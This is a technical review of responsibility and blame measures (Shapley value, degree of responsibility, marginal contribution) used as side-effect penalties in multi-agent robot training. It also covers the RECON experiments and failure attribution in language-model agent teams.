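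Mu and Najib calculate an equilibrium for their two cars at the snowy junction when each car's utility includes a Shapley penalty. The first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. But the formulas behind these figures give both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the positive shares that Mu and Najib calculated earlier for the same case. If the shares are calculated the earlier way and the payoffs stay the same, the first car always brakes and the second never does.

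### The degree of responsibility as a penalty

The degree of responsibility was the only one of the three penalties to get both versions right, and this was not luck. Suppose n identical robots each gain g by crossing, and any k crossings destroy a lawn worth 1. If all of them cross, the total is ng − 1. The best arrangement that spares the lawn has k − 1 robots crossing, for a total of (k − 1)g. Crossing together is better only if

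g > 1/(n − k + 1),

and the right-hand side is each robot's degree of responsibility when all n cross. The robots therefore keep crossing together only when the time saved is worth the lawn.

If ten robots each gain 0.12 by crossing a lawn, and five crossings will destroy it at a loss of 1, the smaller penalty leads to more harm. Each robot's Shapley share is 0.1, which is less than its gain, so all ten can go on crossing, for a total of 0.2 after subtracting the loss of the lawn. The degree of responsibility is 1/6, or about 0.17. Because this penalty exceeds the gain, robots stop crossing until only four still do, so the lawn survives and the total is 0.48.

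This result depends on the robots being identical, on all of them learning, and on the harm either happening or not. It also depends on multiplying the degree of responsibility by the loss, which is not part of Chockler and Halpern's definition. A robot that breaks a $5 flowerpot by itself and a robot that ruins a $600 lawn by itself both have degree 1. If the penalty were the degree alone, a robot would have no reason to prefer breaking the flowerpot to ruining the lawn.

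Multiplying the degree of responsibility by the loss can also make the penalty depend on the damage threshold used to define the outcome. Suppose a van does $599 of damage and the robot adds $1. For the outcome "at least $600 of damage", the robot's degree is 1, so its penalty is $600. For "at least $599", its degree and penalty are both 0. A designer can avoid this jump by treating each dollar as a separate outcome and adding up the degrees. The robot's degree is then 1/2 for the first dollar, 1 for the last and 0 for those between, so its penalty is $1.50. The Shapley value and the marginal contribution both give $1 without splitting up the damage.

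The degree also fails performance monotonicity when only one robot is learning. Suppose a van will ruin a soft lawn worth 4 whatever the robot does, and the robot can either cross the lawn or destroy a flowerbed worth 1. Its penalty is 4 × 1/2 = 2 for the lawn and 1 for the flowerbed, so it destroys the flowerbed, as the Shapley robot did at the pond, and the total harm rises from 4 to 5. A more detailed causal model can remove the robot's responsibility at the pond but not on the lawn, because both vehicles dig up the grass.

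Several agents learning under this penalty may never settle on fixed actions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that a sharing rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game of the type they study only if it is a weighted form of the Shapley value, computed from some table of coalition values that need not be the real one. The marginal contribution meets this condition, but the degree of responsibility does not. In the example of the lawn with the open gate, the groundskeeper and either vehicle each have degree 1 when only those two act. When all three act, the groundskeeper still has degree 1 and each vehicle has degree 1/2, but any table that reproduced the other degrees would give each vehicle 0. Some arrangements of several such lawns therefore have no equilibrium in which every agent sticks to one action. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that even the Shapley value's guarantee can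 fail when payments must stay within a budget and agents have private costs of taking part.

Finally, the degree of responsibility shrinks as participants are added. It is 1 for a robot that ruins a soft lawn alone, but 1/10 for each robot if ten cross. This is a problem only if a robot can influence how many others cross, because the penalty then gives it a reason to get more robots to cross. Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the measure so that an agent could not lower its degree by adding actions of its own, but it can still do so by adding other actors.

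### Drawing another actor into the harm

Suppose the robot is about to cross a soft lawn, causing 4 points of harm. If it leaves clear tracks, a van will follow it and break a sprinkler, adding 1 point. Otherwise, the van will take the path. Leaving tracks raises the total harm from 4 to 5, but whether it raises the robot's penalty depends on how the analyst treats the van.

| | Robot crosses alone | Van follows, its crossing held fixed | Van follows, its crossing treated as an effect |
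|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley penalty | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Degree of responsibility × loss | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Marginal penalty | 4 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, the coalition values take the van's crossing as given. The van would then have ruined the lawn even without the robot, so the robot's marginal contribution is zero, and the other two penalties fall by half. The robot benefits from leaving tracks under all three penalties. Performance monotonicity does not prevent this, because it compares the robot's options with the van's behaviour held fixed.

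The last column uses the equation V = R for the van, so removing the robot removes the van too. All three penalties rise when the robot leaves tracks, although the Shapley penalty rises by only half the extra damage.

Triantafyllou and colleagues get this protection by holding the other agents' policies fixed instead of their actions. A policy gives an action for each situation, so a van whose policy is to follow tracks stays off the lawn when there are no tracks. The effect-set version of the "wonderful life utility" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* goes further by comparing what happened with a case in which the agent and everything it affects are set to fixed values. The proof that this utility makes a system factored applies to that version, so the guarantee is lost if the robot's effect set leaves out the van.

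Newer work tries to measure this influence separately. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the total effect between the other agents and the environment, and includes a test in which a language model gives instructions to two other agents. To find the environment's part, it estimates the outcome if the environment responded to the change but every agent kept its original actions. For the van, that calculation would leave out the sprinkler. A designer could use the decomposition to estimate how much harm a penalty would miss if it were calculated with the other agents' actions fixed.

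Blaming the robot for the van's response may be unfair to the robot's operator, since the van's driver chose to follow the tracks. A court could reasonably assign most of the responsibility for the sprinkler to the driver. But if a training penalty were divided the same way, the robot would learn that leaving tracks brings almost no penalty.

Modelling the response is also harder than writing V = R. A simulator may have no model of how human drivers react. If the van learns, the robot can gradually influence its policy over many episodes, and a comparison that holds the van's current policy fixed will leave out that influence.

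### Efficiency when only one actor is trained

If an insurer uses efficient shares, which add up to the full harm, someone pays each share. A designer training one robot penalizes only that robot, so whether the second vehicle's share brings the total up to the full harm doesn't affect what the robot learns.

The robot's choice depends on how its own penalty changes between its options. At the junction, the first car did not brake because braking reduced its Shapley penalty too little, and a larger multiplier fixed this. No single multiplier works for both versions of the lawn example, because the robot's Shapley share is one half in each, but its detour saves the whole lawn in version B and none of it in version A.

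The marginal contributions in version B add up to twice the value of the lawn, so they would be an absurd way to bill for the damage. But in training, each robot responds only to its own penalty, which correctly equals what its detour would save. Ramaswamy and colleagues make the same point about designing multi-agent systems in general, calling the requirement that agents' rewards add up to total welfare "unwarranted" and showing that dropping it can improve the result. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) notes that only the Shapley value meets this requirement among the rules it studies, so imposing the requirement excludes all the others.

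The case for efficiency, the requirement that shares add up to the total harm, is stronger when every actor is learning. If any one of n identical robots can ruin the lawn, the Shapley value penalizes each of them 1/n of the harm, so they keep crossing together only if their combined gain exceeds the harm. This is the right condition, and it follows directly from efficiency. But the degree of responsibility is also 1/n in this case, and it still gives the right condition when several crossings are needed to ruin the lawn, although the total penalty can then exceed the harm.

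Efficient shares can also become a training penalty without the designer choosing them. Suppose an insurer bills a delivery company for its Shapley share of each accident, and the company trains its robots to reduce its costs. The robots are then penalized according to the insurer's shares, so a robot that could have damaged a flowerbed by itself will learn to help ruin a lawn instead, because its share of the lawn damage is smaller than the full bill for the flowerbed.

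## What the shares cost to compute and how blame-based penalties have performed

A training program may need to compute a penalty for every robot at every step, so computing time limits which measures a designer can use. An insurer dividing one repair bill, by contrast, can leave a computer running overnight.

### Searching for the fewest changes

A program that computes an actor's degree of responsibility has to find the smallest contingency that makes the actor decisive. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that deciding whether an event is an actual cause is NP-complete when every variable has only two values. Roughly, a proposed contingency is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When variables can take more values, even checking can be slow, because part (b) of the definition requires the harm to occur under every combination of resets,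 and each extra variable can double the number of combinations.

Chockler and Halpern show that computing the degree of responsibility is only slightly harder than deciding causation. The possible degrees are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a program can test whether the degree is at least some middle value and rule out half the remaining possibilities each time. A model with 1,000 variables needs about ten tests, each as hard as deciding whether the event is a cause. Computing the degree of blame requires the same work for every situation that the actor considered possible.

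These results describe the worst case, and a search that starts with the smallest contingencies is often much faster. Suppose a robot and 29 other vehicles cross a lawn. To check whether the robot's degree of responsibility is at least 1/3, a program tests the case with no changes, then each of the 29 single changes, then each of the 406 pairs. That is 436 contingencies out of more than 500 million. If none of them works, the robot's degree is at most 1/4. The search takes longer for actors who were further from deciding the outcome and so have less responsibility.

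### Sampling the Shapley and Banzhaf values

Computing exact Shapley and Banzhaf values can't stop early in this way, because they average over the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n actors. A pattern in the harm can reduce the number of values needed. If the thirty vehicles are identical, the harm depends only on how many of them cross, so 31 values are enough.

Computing the value of a single coalition can also take a long time. Mu and Najib's method requires working out how the actors outside the coalition could best prevent the harm. They prove that a computer can check statements about the resulting shares using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but a calculation within that limit can still take exponential time.

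The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For thirty vehicles, 100 orders require about 2,900 coalition values instead of a billion. The shares still add up to the total harm because the vehicles' contributions add up to it in every order.

Sampling orders gives noisy estimates. If the vehicles are identical and the harm has a threshold, each vehicle's true share is 1/30, or 3.3%. With 100 sampled orders, the standard error of the estimate is 1.8 percentage points, more than half the true share. Reducing the standard error to 0.18 points takes 10,000 orders.

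Random outcomes add a second source of noise. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that finds which steps of a language-model agent's run caused a failure. It estimates the probability of failure by rerunning the task several times, keeping some steps fixed and having the model generate the others again. If the same set of steps comes up in a later order, the tool makes a new estimate instead of reusing the first, because reuse would hide the noise and make the result look too certain.

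Shah tested the tool on an artificial case with a known answer. The run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. The exact Shapley shares are 0.455 each, and the tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The marginal contributions would be 0.7 each, and their sum is more than the whole effect.

Random errors in the shares matter less in training than in billing, because a robot learns from many penalties and the errors tend to cancel out, whereas a company pays a particular bill once. A designer can therefore use a single random order of the actors per step. To penalise one robot, the program only needs to simulate the harm done by the actors before it in that order, once with the robot and once without. The marginal contribution takes one simulation. The Banzhaf value allows the same shortcut, with coin tosses instead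 of an order deciding which other actors to include. Learning would be slower because the penalties vary so much, but the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ, doesn't by itself rule out a Shapley penalty.

The degree of responsibility has no equivalent shortcut because it depends on the smallest contingency that works, not on an average. One random contingency can give at most a lower bound on the degree.

### When the other actors' behaviour is uncertain

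All these calculations assume that the analyst knows how the other actors behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that uncertainty about this behavior never increase an agent's blame, and they call an attribution that meets this requirement *Blackstone-consistent*. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

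To guarantee this, a program calculates the agent's share under every pattern of behaviour that fits the evidence and assigns the lowest. Suppose the robot always crosses the soft lawn in version A, and the second vehicle crosses with some probability q. The lawn always dies, and the Shapley shares are 1 − q/2 for the robot and q/2 for the second vehicle.

If q is 0.6, the correct shares are 0.7 and 0.3. But if the analyst knows only that q is between 0.4 and 0.8, the robot gets 0.6, its share when q is 0.8, and the second vehicle gets 0.2, its share when q is 0.4. These add up to 0.8, leaving a fifth of the loss unassigned, because the analyst uses a different value of q for each share.

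The exact minimum is difficult to find, so Triantafyllou and colleagues use a lower bound in their experiments. For each set of agents, they take the lowest possible harm with the agent's real behaviour and subtract the highest possible harm without it. These two figures can be based on contradictory assumptions, which reduces blame further.

Suppose the second vehicle also breaks a sprinkler worth 1 point whenever it crosses. The robot does not affect the sprinkler, and its true marginal contribution is 1 − q, which is at least 0.2. But the lowest possible total harm with both vehicles is 1.4, and the highest without the robot is 1.6, so the lower bound on the robot's contribution is −0.2 and it gets no blame. This helps explain why the adapted marginal contribution fell to zero so easily in the tests.

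The guarantee also takes much more computation. On the graph with four agents, calculating ordinary Shapley values took about 2 seconds on a laptop, and the version that assumes the best joint behaviour consistent with the evidence took just under 4. The Blackstone-consistent version took about 92 seconds because it solves separate optimisation problems for every set of agents. The amount of uncertainty barely affected these times. If a training program had to repeat the calculation 1,000 times, the ordinary version would take about 34 minutes and the Blackstone-consistent version more than 25 hours.

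Protecting an agent from undeserved blame makes sense in an investigation, but in training it can permit avoidable harm. With the sprinkler left out and q at 0.6, the robot's detour saves the lawn 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4 if the lawn is worth 1. If the penalty is the Blackstone-consistent marginal contribution of 0.2 and the detour loses the robot 0.3 points, it will keep crossing. A designer who is unsure about q can use an average of the plausible values. The resulting penalty will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient, but it won't systematically favour the robot.

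### How RECON divides a joint penalty

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments come closest to testing a blame-based side-effect penalty. Their method, RECON (short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the side effects of these plans.
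3. If the joint penalty is above a set tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

The robots plan from a model of their task instead of learning by trial and error. Each robot finds the plans that are best for its task, or close to the best if the designer allows some slack, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Because the penalty only decides among these plans and isn't subtracted from the task reward, a robot with no slack will never arrive late to avoid damage, however large the penalty.

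To calculate blame, RECON asks how far each robot could have lowered the joint penalty by itself. It changes only features that the robot controls and that affect the harm. In the warehouse, for instance, it asks what would have happened if the robot had been carrying a smaller shelf, but doesn't move the robot elsewhere. Let R be the joint penalty, R* the highest joint penalty possible in any state, and mᵢ the lowest that robot i could have achieved by such a change. RECON first calculates

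bᵢ = ½ × [R* + ε + (R − mᵢ)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Robot i's blame is then

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the robots.

The term R − mᵢ is the robot's marginal contribution, with its best alternative as the default action. The rest of the formula keeps blame from being negative and makes the shares add up to R. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say the formula penalises robots less if they are already doing their best, but their penalty doesn't fall to zero, because R* gives every robot a positive bᵢ, even one that couldn't have changed anything.

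If R and R* are both 1 and ε is left out, a robot that could have removed the whole harm has b = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, and one that could have changed nothing has b = ½ × (1 + 0) = ½. If these are the only two robots, the first gets 2/3 of the blame and the second gets 1/3.

The problem grows with the size of the team. If one robot could have prevented all the harm and nine others could not have prevented any, the first gets 2/11 of the blame and the other nine together get 9/11. The split also becomes more even when the harm is small compared with the worst possible harm. With two robots, an actual harm R of 0.1 and a worst possible harm R* of 1, the robot that could have prevented all the harm gets 52% of the blame and the powerless one gets 48%.

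RECON's shares are efficient but give up the null-player property, and they are still not performance monotonic. In the example of the lawn worth 2 points that dies only if both vehicles cross it, the robot's alternative might be a flowerbed worth 1.6. Switching would reduce the damage from 2 to 1.6 but raise the robot's RECON share from 1 to 1.03. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave out such cases because they assume that robots do negligible harm alone.

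### RECON's results

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five maps for each:

- **Seabed.** Underwater robots collect chemical samples and can damage coral if several of them carry samples close to it.
- **Kitchen.** Robots cook soup, and the side effect occurs when they bring ingredients or dishes near the rubbish bins.
- **Warehouse.** Robots carrying large shelves can block narrow corridors, as in the earlier example.

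The experiments compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects, a modified difference reward, and a "considerate" reward that treats the other robots as part of the environment. The basic version of RECON assigns blame only for the robots' original plans, so their new routes may cause side effects that it has not penalised. The experiments also tested two extended versions that use machine learning to predict penalties in other situations. One of them also learns from the hypothetical changes used to calculate blame.

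In simulation, all three versions of RECON reduced side effects more than the other methods when half the robots changed their plans. In a test with 25 robots, changing only the most-blamed robots' plans often removed much of the harm. In some cases, harm remained even when every robot changed its plan, because no route was both harmless and best for the task.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian then tried the seabed task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The table gives the computing time for 100 simulated robots and the percentage of states in which the real robots caused side effects.

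| | Seabed, minutes | Kitchen, minutes | Warehouse, minutes | Real robots, states with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring side effects | – | – | – | 40.3% |
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121 | 9.1 | 46.8% |
| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174 | 10.0 | 38.9% |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205 | 12.4 | – |
| RECON with learning | 5.5 | 254 | 16.1 | – |
| RECON with learning from hypothetical changes | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 | 10.3% |

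The standard deviations for the real robots are between 5 and 7 percentage points, so the difference reward did no better than ignoring side effects, while the extended RECON did far better. RECON took 18–38% longer than the difference reward, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. That is acceptable for a calculation done once before the robots replan.

It is less clear that the blame formula explains RECON's results. The only version of RECON that ran on the real robots had a way to predict penalties in new situations, and the difference reward was run without one. In any one state, RECON also ranks the robots in the same order as their marginal contributions, since R and R* are the same for all of them.

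Rustagi and Saisubramanian's printed formula for the difference-reward baseline subtracts the *highest* joint penalty that the robot could have caused, whereas RECON subtracts the lowest. Under the printed formula, a robot doing as much damage as it could gets little or no blame. If the experiments used that formula, they did not test the marginal contribution.

The simulated harm also differs from the kind that motivated the study, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. With the formula's constants set to 1, one robot causes a penalty of 0.69, a second adds 0.41, and an eleventh adds 0.09. This is closer to version A of the lawn, where the first crossing does the damage, than to version B. With eleven robots, the marginal contributions add up to only 39% of the joint penalty. That need not matter here, because the robots put their tasks first and use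 the penalty to choose between routes that are equally good for the task, so even a small penalty is enough.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected the Shapley value as too slow for hundreds of robots and did not test it. They also did not test the Banzhaf value, average participation or the degree of responsibility, so there is no direct evidence about how these would perform as penalties in the same tasks. In the simulations, some robots kept their old plans, but the monitor knew those plans exactly. A human driver or another company's robot would be harder to predict and might react to the other robots' new plans. The monitor also started with a model of the harm, so the experiments tested how to divide a known penalty, not how to detect harms the designer had overlooked.

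### Failures in teams of language-model agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, the developer wants to know which agent caused the failure. For example, one agent might look up facts, another write a plan and a third carry it out. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether a language model could find the agent and the step at fault by reading the log. In one method the model read the whole log at once, in another it read one step at a time, and in a third it was repeatedly asked which half contained the mistake. According to Shah, the best method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

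*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes such low accuracy to judges that confuse symptoms with causes, and combines Shapley values with causal inference instead. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measures how much computation such attributions require. In its test, three agents worked independently on parts of 50 medical questions, and a program combined their answers. Exact Shapley values required seven runs, one for each non-empty set of agents, while the marginal contribution required four, one with the full team and one without each agent.

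Jiang and colleagues' own method, SLIC, uses only the original run. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the agents whose statements support it, and SLIC calculates Shapley values from those links. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the agents matches the exact Shapley ranking. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

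| | Model calls per question | Agreement with the exact Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 95.9 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| SLIC | 13.7 | 0.814 |

With three agents, computing the marginal contribution instead of the Shapley value saves less than half the calls. With ten, it would need 11 runs instead of 1,023. Its low agreement with the Shapley value is not necessarily an error, since the two measures are bound to differ when two agents supply the same fact.

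These scores measure contributions to a good answer, and SLIC may be less reliable for harm. Jiang and colleagues examined SLIC's worst errors and found that it had sometimes reversed the sign of a penalty for bad content and sometimes divided a joint failure unevenly. In another test, they found agents that contributed little to the answer but could ruin it if they went wrong, so an agent's share of a good result is a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

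*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested attribution on financial losses with known causes. The agents were simple programs, not language models, so Sharma could replay each case exactly. The agents handled payment problems using messages from other systems, and some messages arrived late or not at all. In one kind of case, a customer has paid but the message confirming the payment never arrives, so the agent closes the case and the customer never receives the goods.

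Sharma planted faults in 365 cases where the messages were to blame and added harmless faults as distractions. The table shows how often each method identified the true cause.

| | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the agent's actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repairing one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Finding the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% |
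| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns correspond to versions B and A of the lawn. Repairing a single message gives that message's marginal contribution, so this method fails in the last column. The third method is close to the degree of responsibility, because each message in a smallest set of two has a degree of 1/2. It also took little computation, since no case that Sharma checked needed more than two repairs. Sampled Shapley values came within 1.88% of the exact shares.

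The first row shows what happens when the model leaves out an actor. A method that can change only the agents' actions cannot attribute losses to lost messages, so it attributed all $114,383 of the losses from those messages to the agents. Switching between the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility would not have corrected this. If a designer used such figures as a training penalty, the agents would be penalized for faults in systems they do not control.
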